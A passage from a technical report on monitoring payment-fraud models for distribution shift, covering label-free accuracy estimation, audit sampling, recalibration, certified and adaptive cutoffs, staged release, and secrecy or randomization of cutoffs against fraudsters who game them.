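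In one test, the researchers gradually rotated handwritten digits until they were upside down. Estimates of the network's accuracy were off by an average of 49 percentage points using average confidence and 48 using ATC. IUPM was off by 10 points, or by 7 with some fresh labels. Its advantage was much smaller on a set of photographs with seven gradual distortions, where it was off by 5.4 points and ATC by 6.6. ATC was more accurate than IUPM when the distortion was rotation.

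IUPM sometimes needed fresh labels to estimate accuracy well. On an artificial dataset of rotating clusters, its estimates were off by about 29 to 30 points without fresh labels and by about 3 with them. Labelling the most uncertain cases took 15 rounds, compared with 32 to 35 for cases chosen at random. But each round labelled half of the current cases, which few payment firms could do.

The most realistic test used American yearbook portraits. Koebler and colleagues trained a network to classify students as male or female from portraits taken between 1930 and 1934, then followed its accuracy from 1936 to 2013. Accuracy stayed almost constant until 1966, dropped sharply, and had partly recovered by 1996. Of the methods tested, only IUPM detected the drop. Accuracy likely fell because young men around 1980 wore their hair much as young women had around 1930.

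Hairstyles change slowly, and people don't change them to fool a classifier. Fraudsters can switch tactics overnight, which breaks the method's assumption that change is gradual. Koebler and colleagues did not test the method on fraud, and they say it may not suit shifts that are not gradual.

### Estimating more than accuracy

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of confidence methods. A model trained mostly on one class tends to be overconfident in predictions of that class and underconfident in predictions of rare ones. A single correction for all classes can therefore get the overall average right but each class wrong. The paper's tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each predicted class. It then combines several confidence measures and estimates precision, detection rate and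 F1 as well as accuracy.

Li and colleagues tested the method on six image tasks. On the three classification tasks, it reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 4.9 points, for the best existing method, to 3.1. Precision was much harder to estimate. The error fell only from 27.3 points to 24.1, so if the estimated block precision were 86%, the true figure could easily be 62%. In a severe test where the new data contained only the two rarest classes, accuracy estimates with class-specific corrections were still off by an average of 21.7 points, down from 27.0 without them.

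MOVAL is designed for medical images that come from a different scanner or hospital. It assumes that labels keep their meaning and the population stays similar, and preferably that the share of each class stays about the same. When positive cases are extremely rare, its developers advise treating precision estimates as only indicative and confirming them with a modest labelled sample.

That advice applies to most fraud teams, because fraud is rare, its share changes, and the precision of the block band is one of the figures the firm most needs. One of MOVAL's diagnostics may work better for fraud. If different measures of confidence give very different accuracy estimates, the shift may be too severe for any of the estimates to be reliable, and people should check some cases.

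### Checking every day without piling up false alarms

Checking any measure daily also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is reasonable once a year. If a firm runs it every day and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%. Dividing the 5% among all the planned tests would keep the overall chance at or below 5%, but each test would be much less likely to detect a real change.

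*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that a firm can run as often as it likes. The test needs true labels, though they may arrive late and only for some cases. The firm first uses old labelled cases to calculate an upper bound on the model's original error rate. As new labels arrive, it updates a lower bound on the current error rate. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

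Unlike an ordinary confidence limit, the lower bound holds at all times at once. If the firm sets the total allowance at 5%, the chance that a harmless change ever causes an alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran a simulation with a 10% allowance. When they recalculated an ordinary limit after each new observation, its false alarm rate quickly exceeded 10%, while the rate for their bound stayed within 10%.

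The tolerance lets the test ignore changes that do little harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit-recognition network on distorted images and set the alarm for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only shifts and similar transformations of the digits were consistently harmful, though they looked like the mildest distortion to the human eye. When they added three levels of fog to photographs, only the heaviest consistently set off the alarm.

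When errors are rare, bounds that use the variance of the outcomes can be much tighter than bounds that don't. For 10,000 checked approvals, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores the variance, gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points, twelve times the 0.1% error rate in the standing example. A common variance-based bound gives about 0.2 points for a single check, though bounds that hold at all times are somewhat wider. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that variance-based bounds detected harmful shifts sooner.

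If cases keep changing, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. To catch such a rise, the firm can start a new test each day and raise an alarm when any one of the tests does. If each test is allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms would come at least 100 days apart on average.

The same kind of bound works for any yes-or-no quantity, including whether the machine blocked a payment. A firm could therefore apply it to today's share of payments blocked without waiting for labels, but it would detect harmless changes in that share as well as harmful ones. With labels, the result applies only to the kinds of payment that people have checked. Labels from the review band alone would not reveal a problem among approvals, so firms also need audit samples.

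### Changes that leave every signal the same

Suppose that 100 customers a day who would have paid a real builder now pay a thief who has sent them a false invoice. They use their own phones and pay the usual amounts. The thief's account is new to them, but the builder's would have been too. The machine still approves 97,120 payments, and every feature and score has the same distribution as before, but fraud among approvals has doubled to 0.2%. Label-free signals depend only on features and scores, so they all have the same values as the day before.

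Fraudsters can come close to the same result by copying good customers. If they send 100 extra payments a day with ordinary features and low scores, the PSI on the three bands is zero to seven decimal places. Average confidence, CBPE and ATC all treat these payments as almost certainly good. IUPM would match them to honest payments from the month before. The labels inherited from those payments would agree, so IUPM's uncertainty would stay low and it would not request fresh labels.

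The table shows how each signal would respond, assuming that the model and its cutoffs stay the same.

| Signal | Label shift: fraud triples but looks the same | Covariate shift: new mix, same risk for each kind | Concept drift: same features, more of them fraud | Extra fraud that scores like good payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block share | Rises from 0.7% to 1.9% | Changes if the new mix scores higher or lower | No change | Almost no change |
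| PSI on three bands | 0.014, "stable" | Rises if many payments change band | No change | Almost no change |
| Tests on input features | Small change, easy to miss | Usually the clearest signal | No change | Little or no change if the disguise is good |
| Average confidence and CBPE | Wrong until the firm corrects the base rate | About right if the scores stay calibrated | No change | Almost no change |
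| ATC | Changes, but not reliably by the right amount | Often better than average confidence, worst on new subtypes | No change | Almost no change |
| IUPM | May miss a sudden rise | About right if the change is gradual | No change | Little or no change |
| Sequential test on late labels from approvals | Alarm after the delay | Alarm only if errors rise beyond the tolerance | Alarm after the delay | Alarm after the delay, if someone finds the fraud |

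## Collecting fresh labels, recalibrating and resetting the cutoffs

Monitoring without labels can completely miss well-disguised fraud, so a firm that suspects its cutoffs are out of date needs the true outcomes of recent payments. It can use these to find which band no longer performs as promised, choose a repair, and test the repair before relying on it.

### What ordinary labels leave out

A payment firm gets some labels in the normal course of business, but each kind covers mainly one band.

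| Label | Usual delay | Band it covers | Cases it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardholder's dispute | Days to months | Approve | Frauds the victim never notices or reports |
| Customer's appeal | Whenever the customer complains | Block | Honest customers who give up and pay another way |
| Reviewer's decision | Minutes to days | Mostly review | Well-hidden frauds |

Because disputes arrive late, *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) treats recent payment data as only partly complete. Suppose 60% of frauds lead to a dispute within 30 days. If the machine approved 100 frauds in a day, only 60 will have been disputed a month later, and a firm that ignores the delay will think fraud is falling. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, an early talk about Stripe's fraud models, Manapat describes waiting 60 days for disputes to arrive, so the newest data used to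 test a model were already two months old at launch.

A firm can also get labels by asking customers for more evidence. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports on an app that flagged 12,474 transactions as suspicious and asked the customers to verify their payment method. Of these transactions, 7,612 passed, and only 12 of those led to a chargeback. Unless a great many victims failed to report fraud, about 60% of the flagged transactions were honest. Such checks let a firm learn fairly cheaply about payments it would otherwise block.

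Nobody can dispute a payment that an automatic system blocked, and *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) argues that a firm can't count such payments as labelled cases. Appeals are an unreliable substitute for disputes as a source of labels, because fraudsters can appeal too.

### How many cases to audit

To measure the error in an automatic band, a firm needs people to check an audit sample, which is a set of cases drawn at random from that band. It needs a separate sample from each band, because the number of frauds the machine approves doesn't show how many honest customers it blocks.

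A small sample is enough to detect a large drop in precision in the block band. In the standing example, 86% of blocks are frauds, so 100 audited blocks should contain about 86 frauds, give or take three or four. If precision has fallen to 55%, they should contain about 55, a gap that chance would almost never produce. Detecting a fall to 80% would take several hundred audits.

The approve band needs far more audited cases. At the usual fraud rate of 0.10%, 10,000 audited approvals contain about 10 frauds. If the rate triples, they contain about 31, which is a clear difference. But 1,000 audited approvals would contain about one fraud before the change and three after it, and a sample that size at the usual rate has three or more about 9% of the time. Auditing 10,000 approvals over a month adds 333 cases a day, or 15%, to the reviewers' work.

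Frauds are so rare here that if reviewers wrongly label one good payment in a thousand as fraud, 10,000 audits produce about ten false fraud labels, which doubles the estimate. Someone should therefore check every fraud found in the approve band a second time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes measuring how often reviewers accept a machine's errors, change its correct answers, and disagree with each other.

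Auditing more cases can reduce people's total workload, because better evidence lets the machine decide more cases. Deng simulated this on online payments with labels arriving after three days. When people audited 5% of payments, they handled 27.0% of all payments, because the evidence supported less automation. At a 10% audit rate they handled 23.2%, and at 30% the audits themselves raised the figure to 37.6%.

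### Sampling more near the cutoff

A firm can find more frauds with the same number of audits by checking more of the payments that are likely to be fraudulent. Suppose the riskiest 5% of approvals, just below the cutoff, contain 80 of the day's 100 approved frauds. If the firm draws 5,000 audits from that slice and 5,000 from the rest of the band, it finds about 82 frauds near the cutoff and one elsewhere.

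The raw rate, 83 in 10,000, is eight times too high because the sample contains too many risky payments. The firm corrects this by weighting each payment by its share of the band divided by its share of the sample. Payments near the cutoff make up 5% of the band but 50% of the sample, so each counts as 0.1. The others make up 95% of the band and 50% of the sample, so each counts as 1.9. The sample has 82 frauds near the cutoff and 1 elsewhere, so the corrected rate is 82 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9, or about 10 frauds in 10,000. This estimate is about as precise as one from 22,000 audits spread evenly over the band.

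The rest of the band still needs a decent share of the audits. If fraudsters get 200 extra frauds a day through with very low scores, 5,000 audits there should find about 12 frauds instead of one. With only 500 audits there, the firm would expect to find one and might easily find none.

Manapat describes the same method for blocked payments. At first, the system let a random 5% through and waited to see which cardholders disputed, so each released payment counted as 20 blocked ones. Under a better policy, it released many payments that scored just above the cutoff and hardly any with the highest scores, because those are almost certainly fraudulent. A released payment that had a 20% chance of release counted as five.

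These records also let the firm test a higher blocking cutoff without launching it. Because it has released some payments at every score, it can estimate how many frauds and honest payments it would block with a cutoff of 62 instead of 50. But the method costs money. In the running example, releasing 5% of blocked payments at random would let through 30 frauds a day on top of the 100 that the machine already approves. It seems sensible to have people check a sample of blocked payments first and release payments only where their checks leave real doubt.

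Violations are also rare on content platforms. YouTube's analysts found that uniform samples usually held too few violating videos for an accurate estimate, so they also sampled some videos more heavily than others (*Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Unofficial Google Data Science, 2019). Thompson, Yang and Farooq (2026) at Pinterest draw a daily sample from what users saw. They favour risky and widely viewed content, and choose the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased.

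Pinterest uses a multimodal language model to label the sampled items, which makes daily measurement affordable but adds another model that can drift. The company therefore keeps a reference set labelled by subject experts. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes using this set to compare language models, improve their prompts and handle changes in policy. A platform with such a set can check whether a measured rise in violations is real or comes from a change in how its model labels posts.

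Labelling the most uncertain cases, as Koebler and colleagues do, is different from an audit. Those labels can improve an estimate, but a firm can't treat the error rate among them as the error rate of the whole band. Reweighting can't correct for the cases that had no chance of being picked.

### Moving the cutoff, recalibrating or retraining

Once the firm has fresh labels, it can check whether the model still ranks payments well. If it does, moving the cutoff may be enough. The firm measures the fraud rate in narrow score ranges and stops approving payments where the rate becomes too high. Moving the cutoff requires good evidence only near the possible cutoffs and leaves the model unchanged, and the firm can reverse the change in minutes.

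Recalibration is worth the extra work when the firm uses the scores for more than one decision. It may need probabilities to compare an expensive order with a cheap one, or it may serve merchants who each choose their own cutoff. There are three common methods:

- Platt scaling multiplies each score's log-odds by one number and adds another. With only two numbers to fit, a few hundred labelled cases can be enough, provided they include several dozen frauds.
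- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises. It can correct errors of almost any shape, but it usually needs thousands of cases, and it gives everything on one step the same probability, so the firm can't place a cutoff within a step.
- Temperature scaling, described earlier, has only one number to fit, so it needs the fewest labelled cases. It suits scores that are too extreme or too cautious.

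In the gift-card example, payments scored 0.002, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.24 had fraud rates of 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Platt scaling can correct this by adding 1.6 to the log-odds of every score and leaving the multiplier at 1. All four corrected scores are then within about a percentage point of the true rate.

Godau and colleagues fitted a similar correction for medical images without new labels. They took old labelled cases, weighted each class to match its expected share in the new data, and fitted a temperature plus one added term per class. Calibration error stayed close to zero even when one class was ten times as common as another. Like other corrections for label shift, this one would not help with a new kind of fraud.

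If the ranking has got worse, the firm has to retrain the model. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small open language models that, like Jev, choose from a list of options. On customer messages to a bank, with 77 possible intents, one model was right 18% of the time and badly overconfident. Fine-tuning on other tasks followed by temperature scaling cut its calibration error from 0.47 to 0.11, but raised accuracy only to 19%. Training it on 300 labelled bank messages raised accuracy to 47%. With 150 messages it reached 40%, and with 75 their system rejected the update because the improvement was too uncertain.

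Retraining can also produce a worse model if the old model's blocks leave gaps in the training data. Manapat describes a Stripe model that was trained a year after its predecessor, on the same amount of data, and did much worse. The earlier model had blocked much of the obvious fraud, so those payments had no outcomes for the new model to learn from. Fraudsters had also adapted, but Manapat doesn't think that explains such a large drop. The remedy was to train on the randomly released payments, weighting each one to represent the blocked payments it stood for.

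A firm might instead label every blocked payment as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that some of these payments are legitimate, so each generation of models learns from the false positives of the last. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) finds that reviewing only the most suspicious insurance claims can also teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims for review at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to how likely it is to be fraudulent.

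Retraining a model also changes its scores, so evidence collected at the old cutoffs no longer applies. That is a good reason to try a simpler repair first if the existing model still ranks cases well.

### Allowing for chance in a new cutoff

A new cutoff needs a margin for sampling error. Suppose the firm checks 300 approvals and finds no fraud. If the true fraud rate were 0.76%, a sample of 300 would still contain no fraud one time in ten. So at 90% confidence, the firm can say only that the rate is no higher than 0.76%.

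For n clean cases and a permitted chance δ of being wrong, the upper bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). Solving this formula for n gives the number of clean cases needed to support each limit, which the table lists.

| Limit on the error rate | Clean cases needed at 90% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

These are the smallest possible samples, since finding even one fraud raises the bound. The standing example's approve band has about 0.1% fraud, so 2,302 audits would find no fraud only about 9% of the time. After 10,000 audits with 10 frauds, the 90% upper bound is 0.15%, so the firm could promise a fraud rate of at most 0.2% with this cutoff. To promise at most 0.1%, it would have to lower the cutoff until the true rate was well below 0.1%.

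A firm that tries many cutoffs and keeps the one that looks best is likely to pick one that was just lucky. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes a standard procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, which calculates an upper bound on the risk of each candidate cutoff and accepts only one whose bound is within the limit. A related method, Learn-then-Test, tests the candidates in an order fixed in advance, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds that the firm should then check the chosen cutoff on cases that weren't used to choose it, and never loosen it after seeing the errors.

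This margin doesn't cover later changes in the cases, so Deng adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. In the record described earlier, the upper bound was 1.9%, the limit was 2% and the audits were on average 15 days old. If the fraud rate could rise by 0.02 percentage points a day, the firm would have to add 0.3 points. The total would be 2.2%, which is over the limit, so the firm couldn't use that cutoff.

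Even a modest allowance greatly reduces the share of cases the machine can decide. On the same online payments, it could decide 84% of cases with no allowance, 53% with an allowance of 0.02 points a day, and 5% with 0.05 points. But setting the allowance too low can let the machine decide cases in an unsafe band. When Deng simulated such a band, the rule wrongly authorized it up to 61% of the time with half the true allowance declared, and at most 4% of the time with the full allowance. Managers can't determine the right allowance from old audits, so they have to judge how fast fraud might change.

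### SHIFT-JEV

Saeed and colleagues tested certified cutoffs on data that differed from the data used to set them. Their system, SHIFT-JEV, estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong, using the model's confidence, the gap between its top two options and several other signals. It answers only if this risk is below a cutoff certified by Learn-then-Test at 90% confidence. It uses half of the labelled calibration cases to fit the risk estimate and propose cutoffs, and the other half to certify them.

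The system keeps a second cutoff, the stricter of those certified on familiar data and on two practice shifts. It switches to this one when an input looks unfamiliar or a drift alarm goes off, so an alarm can never loosen the cutoff.

The main experiment set a limit of 10% errors among the answers given. It used two models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and tested each on nine shifted datasets across three training runs, for a total of 27 tests per model.

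| Rule | Tests over the limit, small / large model | Share of cases answered, small / large |
|---|---|---|
| Model's top probability, certified cutoff | 15 / 5 | 43% / 56% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 / 9 | 54% / 74% |
| Simpler risk estimate, one certified cutoff | 5 / 3 | 38% / 56% |
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 / 6 | 33% / 60% |
| SHIFT-JEV with the stricter cutoff for every case | 3 / 2 | 33% / 53% |

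A better risk estimate helped the small model a lot, but switching cutoffs case by case added little. Always using the stricter cutoff worked best, though Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results and say it needs confirming. No rule that answered a useful share of cases stayed within the limit in every test.

With a 5% limit, SHIFT-JEV answered almost nothing on the shifted data. The calibration sets were too small to certify that limit unless the model made almost no errors. In one run, the search stopped when the strictest candidate cutoff failed, although looser ones would have passed. This can happen because a very strict cutoff accepts few cases, so its margin for chance can be wider than a looser cutoff's.

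The drift alarm helped in most simulated streams. On general-knowledge questions, where the models were often confidently wrong, switching to the stricter cutoff reduced the share of streams over the 10% limit from 98% to 44% for the small model, but only from 100% to 84% for the large one. On one set of customer requests, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the small model because the stricter cutoff removed more good answers than bad ones.

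When only the mix of correct answers changed, alarms based on confidence or on the inputs almost always missed the change. A simple test comparing how often the model gave each answer caught 95% to 99% of these changes. The payment firm could do the equivalent by counting the payments in each band, though the changes in this experiment were much larger than a rise in fraud from 1% to 3%.

### Adjusting after every outcome

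Instead of waiting for a full audit, a firm can move its cutoff a little after each outcome. The best-known method comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Conformal inference uses past errors to give a range or set of answers that should contain the truth with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Ordinary versions need new cases to resemble old ones. The adaptive version corrects itself with one line:

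new α = current α + γ × (target error rate − error)

Here α is the error rate the method aims for when it uses past cases to set the next range. The error is 1 if the last range missed the truth and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the size of the steps. Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005. With a target of 10%, each miss lowers α by 0.0045 and makes the next range wider, while each success raises α by 0.0005. The steps cancel when one miss occurs for every nine successes.

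A larger γ lets the method follow a change sooner, but makes it swing between ranges that are too wide and too narrow. A payment firm could use the same rule for its lower cutoff by counting each automatically approved fraud as an error.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error approaches the target however the cases change. With γ at 0.005 and a 10% target, the average error after T outcomes is within 181/T of the target, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 after 10,000. A firm would need about 200,000 outcomes to guarantee an average within 0.1 percentage points of a 0.1% fraud target. The guarantee holds even with a poor model, because the rule can keep widening its range until it includes every possible answer and makes no errors. For the payment firm, this would mean sending every payment to human reviewers.

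The average guarantee does not limit errors on any one day. A firm could have an error rate of 0.5% on each of 29 days and 15.5% on the thirtieth, and still average 1%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the average guarantee weaker than the usual one. In the stock-market experiments, the adaptive method stayed near its 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed version did not. However, each point on those charts averages about two years of trading days.

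The adaptive rule also requires every outcome, but firms learn only some. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to this case. People check every decision whose confidence is below a cutoff, plus a random few above it. If they check 5% of the decisions above the cutoff, each error they find there counts as 20, because 19 similar errors probably went unseen.

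Suppose the firm wants at most 10% of the machine's errors to escape review. With a step size of 0.01, an error found by spot check raises the confidence cutoff by 0.17. An error found among the cases that people always check lowers it by 0.001. These steps balance when 10% of errors escape. But when errors are rare, the cutoff could jump after each spot-checked fraud. Smaller steps would reduce the jumps but make the cutoff slower to react.

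The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each case after seeing which earlier cases people checked. Its margin shrinks as the number of errors grows, so the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. For that situation, Gibbs and colleagues offer a version that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. But in the running example, a 5% spot check would require 4,856 audits a day, more than twice the reviewers' current workload.

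In tests on screening harmful chatbot responses and labelling text and images, error rates were mostly close to the target. On one set of 1,361 responses, two of the three methods slightly exceeded the target. Errors were common in the two screening tests, at 21% and 30% of decisions, so these results don't show how well the method would work when only one approval in a thousand is fraudulent. The method also assumes that the people checking are always right.

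### How an opponent can move the cutoff

A patient fraudster can exploit an automatic rule that loosens after good outcomes. Suppose the firm uses the adaptive rule with a target of 1%. A fraudster sends 1,000 small, genuine payments. Together they raise α from 1% to 6%, and the firm starts approving riskier payments. It then takes about ten frauds to bring α back down. Ten frauds in 1,010 payments is an average of about 1%, so the guarantee holds. But the fraudster has chosen when the frauds happen and can make each one large, because the rule counts errors regardless of how much money is lost.

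Late labels make this easier. If the firm counts a payment as good until someone disputes it, a new wave of fraud looks like a run of good outcomes, and the cutoff keeps loosening for weeks.

The upper cutoff can move in the wrong direction even when no opponent is adapting. If the firm counts every blocked payment as a confirmed fraud, precision appears to be 100%. A rule that targets 85% would then block more payments. The firm would count those as frauds too, so the rule would keep blocking more until customer complaints led someone to intervene.

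A firm can protect its cutoff from data that fraudsters have manipulated by updating only from random audits and limiting how far the cutoff moves in a day. The SHIFT-JEV approach of letting an alarm tighten the cutoff but never loosen it seems a good default, with people approving any loosening after a fresh audit. However, a fraudster who can set off alarms can then push more honest payments into review.

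### Shadow running and staged release

Before a new model or cutoff takes over, the firm can run it in shadow, which means the old system still handles each payment while the firm records what the new one would have done. Within a day, the firm can see whether the new system would block twice as many payments or overflow the review queue. It can also send human reviewers the payments on which the two systems disagree, since the change would affect only those.

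Shadow running can't show how fraudsters will respond to a new model, because they see only the old system's decisions. At Persona, for example, attackers left within hours of a new model's launch. The firm also can't learn the outcomes of payments the old system blocks unless it releases or checks some of them.

Next, the firm can release the new pair of cutoffs live on a small share of cards, say 10% chosen at random, and keep the old pair for the rest. It should assign whole cards rather than single payments, or a fraudster whose payment fails could retry the same card under the other cutoffs. If the bands stay about the same size, the new block band gets 70 payments a day, so collecting 100 blocks to audit takes a day and a half. The new approve band gets about ten frauds a day, or 300 in a month. Once the disputes are in, a 20% rise in fraud would stand out against the cards on the old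 cutoffs, which went through the same holidays and fraud waves. The firm can therefore extend a new upper cutoff to more cards within days but may need two or three months to extend a new lower cutoff.

Meta has described a similar loosening for code review. Its RADAR system scores the risk of each proposed change and can approve low-risk changes automatically. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the company raised the cutoff from the 25th to the 50th percentile of risk, after which the system approved about 60% of the changes it reviewed. The paper compares periods before and after the move, so other changes at the company may have affected the results. The code comes from employees, who have much less reason than fraudsters to look for the cutoff.

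SHIFT-JEV releases a retrained model only if it passes a formal test. The new model must beat the old one on held-out new cases by more than chance would easily explain, and it may lose at most five percentage points of accuracy on older kinds of case. Otherwise the system rolls the update back. In all three runs with the small model, the test accepted every useful update and rejected every update trained on unchanged data. With the large model, it also rejected improvements of 2.5 to 7.5 points on financial news, because 80 test cases were too few to confirm them.

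## Hiding, randomizing or moving the cutoff

A staged release can show that a new cutoff works, but fraudsters can still find it the way they found the last one, sometimes in as few as ten trial payments. A firm can make this harder by keeping its rule secret, drawing the cutoff at random, or moving the cutoff and disguising the scores near it. All of these have drawbacks, including some for honest customers.

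### Secrecy

The evidence that secrecy helps is indirect. Bunching appeared in Colombia's poverty scores once officials knew the formula, but researchers found none at the Danish bank Spar Nord, whose thresholds are confidential. The two cases also differ in ways other than secrecy. A bank doesn't tell customers when it flags a transfer, so launderers can't find the threshold by trial and error, whereas someone paying by card learns within seconds whether the payment was approved.

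Hiding how scores are calculated may matter more than hiding the cutoff. Stripe publishes its default block cutoff, 75, but fraudsters gain little from knowing it unless they can predict an order's score. To do that, they need to know which features raise the score and by how much.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its outcomes. Their paper introduced the standard model for studying rules that people can game. In this model, a firm publishes a rule, people see it and may change their features, and the firm then classifies the changed features. People make a change only if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort it takes, so the firm looks for the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded.

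This often means a stricter cutoff. Suppose fraudsters find it worthwhile to lower an order's score by up to 40 points. To stop every fraud that would otherwise score 300 or more, a firm then has to block orders scoring 260 or more. This also blocks honest orders scoring 260 to 299, unless those customers adjust their orders to score below 260.

Hardt and colleagues tested the approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the assumed costs were quite wrong. They accept that in some settings a firm may still need secrecy to classify well.

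### When secrecy makes the firm less accurate

A lender that expects gaming raises its cutoff and counts on creditworthy applicants to adjust too, for instance by using less of their card limit. If these applicants don't know the rule, some will change the wrong thing or stop just short of the cutoff, and the lender will turn them away.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) call the resulting rise in error the "price of opacity". They simulated it on 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper, using the platform's own risk ratings as the truth. Each simulated applicant guessed the rule from the outcomes of some other applicants. When applicants saw very few outcomes, the lender's error was about 9 percentage points higher than if it had published its rule. When they saw 4,096 each, it was still about 4 points higher.

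The harm to applicants was larger. When they had few outcomes to learn from, about half of the creditworthy applicants who would have been approved under a published rule were not. People with few contacts see few outcomes, so secrecy hurts them most. To reduce this disadvantage, volunteers in Germany donated their data to a project that tried to reverse-engineer the secret credit-scoring formula of the company SCHUFA.

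Secrecy can raise error, but Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where it lowered error. Their main result concerns a lender that designs its rule as if everyone knew it and then hides it. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses about the rule could still learn a good one. A payment firm is less exposed to the error secrecy can cause, because honest cardholders rarely change a purchase to get a better fraud score. Its bigger problem with secrecy is that the rule may not stay secret.

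### Drawing the cutoff at random

A random cutoff can keep working even after fraudsters know exactly how the firm draws it. Suppose a firm approves every order that scores below a cutoff. A fraudster can shape an order to score just under 950, 900 or 850, but a lower score means less profit. If the firm approves the order, the fraudster earns $200, $140 or $90 respectively. If the firm blocks it, the fraudster loses $50.

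| Order scores just under | Profit if approved | Average profit, cutoff always 900 | Average profit, cutoff drawn equally from 850, 900 and 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| 900 | $140 | $140 | $77 |
| 950 | $200 | −$50 | $33 |

The fraudster earns $140 every time against a fixed cutoff of 900. Against the random cutoff, an order just under 900 gets through two times in three and earns an average of (2 × 140 − 50) / 3, or $77. An order just under 950 gets through only one time in three. The fraudster does best with the most heavily disguised order, which earns $90.

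A fixed cutoff of 850 would also limit the fraudster to $90, but it would block many more honest orders. Suppose 60 honest orders a day score 850 to 899, 30 score 900 to 949, and 15 score 950 or more.

| Cutoff | Fraudster's best average profit | Honest orders blocked a day |
|---|---|---|
| Always 950 | $200 | 15 |
| Always 900 | $140 | 45 |
| Always 850 | $90 | 105 |
| 850, 900 or 950 with equal chances | $90 | 55 |
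| 850 for 27% of orders, 900 for 18%, 950 for 55% | $90 | 45 |

The draw in the last row limits the fraudster as well as a cutoff of 850 does, yet blocks no more honest customers than a cutoff of 900. But it depends on a good estimate of the fraudster's costs. It holds the fraudster's profit to $90 only if a blocked order costs the fraudster at least about $45, while the equal draw does so as long as the loss is at least $10. The draw in the last row is also less effective against fraudsters who know nothing about the cutoffs. An order scoring 920 gets through 55% of the time, whereas a fixed cutoff of 900 would always block it.

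Retries are a bigger threat. If a fraudster can resend a blocked order until a lenient cutoff comes up, an order just under 900 fails once for every two successes. It then earns an average of $115 ($140 − $25), more than playing safe. The firm can prevent this by drawing one cutoff per card and keeping it for a while, so the same order gets the same decision. But the fraudster can then probe for that card's cutoff, so the firm also has to limit attempts.

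### Keeping to the random rule

Braverman and Garg work out the theory for a single score in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020). If the chance of acceptance rises gradually enough with the score, nobody gains by changing their score. In one of their examples, applicants have marks from 1 to 100, and those with 50 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and each extra mark they gain subtracts 1/3 from their payoff. A fixed cutoff of 52 sorts everyone correctly, because applicants with 50 or 51 raise their marks to 52, while those below 50 gain nothing by doing so.

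With one applicant at each mark, the two qualified ones put a total of 1 unit of effort into gaining marks that prove nothing. The school could instead accept a third of applicants with 49 marks, two thirds of those with 50 and everyone above that. Gaining another mark would then never be worth more than the effort it takes. The school would make two thirds of an error on average, but nobody would waste any effort. This rule scores better on Braverman and Garg's measure, which subtracts that effort from accuracy, though here the applicants benefit and the school becomes less accurate. In other examples, randomizing makes the school more accurate.

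The school has a reason to abandon its random rule. Once nobody is gaming, the marks are genuine, and the school would do best to accept exactly those with 50 or more. If applicants expect that, they will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one, the firm could do even better by abandoning it after people have responded. They suggest that committing to noisier information may be easier, for example by restricting what the firm may see.

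A payment firm faces the same temptation. If bunching disappears after the firm randomizes the cutoff, someone will probably point to the frauds that got through when the cutoff was 950 and propose going back to 900.

### Mixing whole models

A firm can also choose at random between models. Geary and Gouk (2026), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study a firm that announces its models and their probabilities, then draws one for each case. The best such mixture can't do worse than the best single model, because the firm can give one model a probability of 100%.

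They find three ways a mixture can discourage gaming. Suppose approval is worth $200 and the firm uses each of two models half the time.

- Dilution: a fraudster can afford to fool either model but not both. The fraudster picks one and gets approved half the time instead of always.
- Deterrence: fooling either model costs $150. That would be worthwhile for certain approval, but not for a half chance, which is worth only $100.
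- Settling: one model would approve the case anyway, and fooling the other costs $120. The fraudster accepts the half chance and doesn't pay for the rest.

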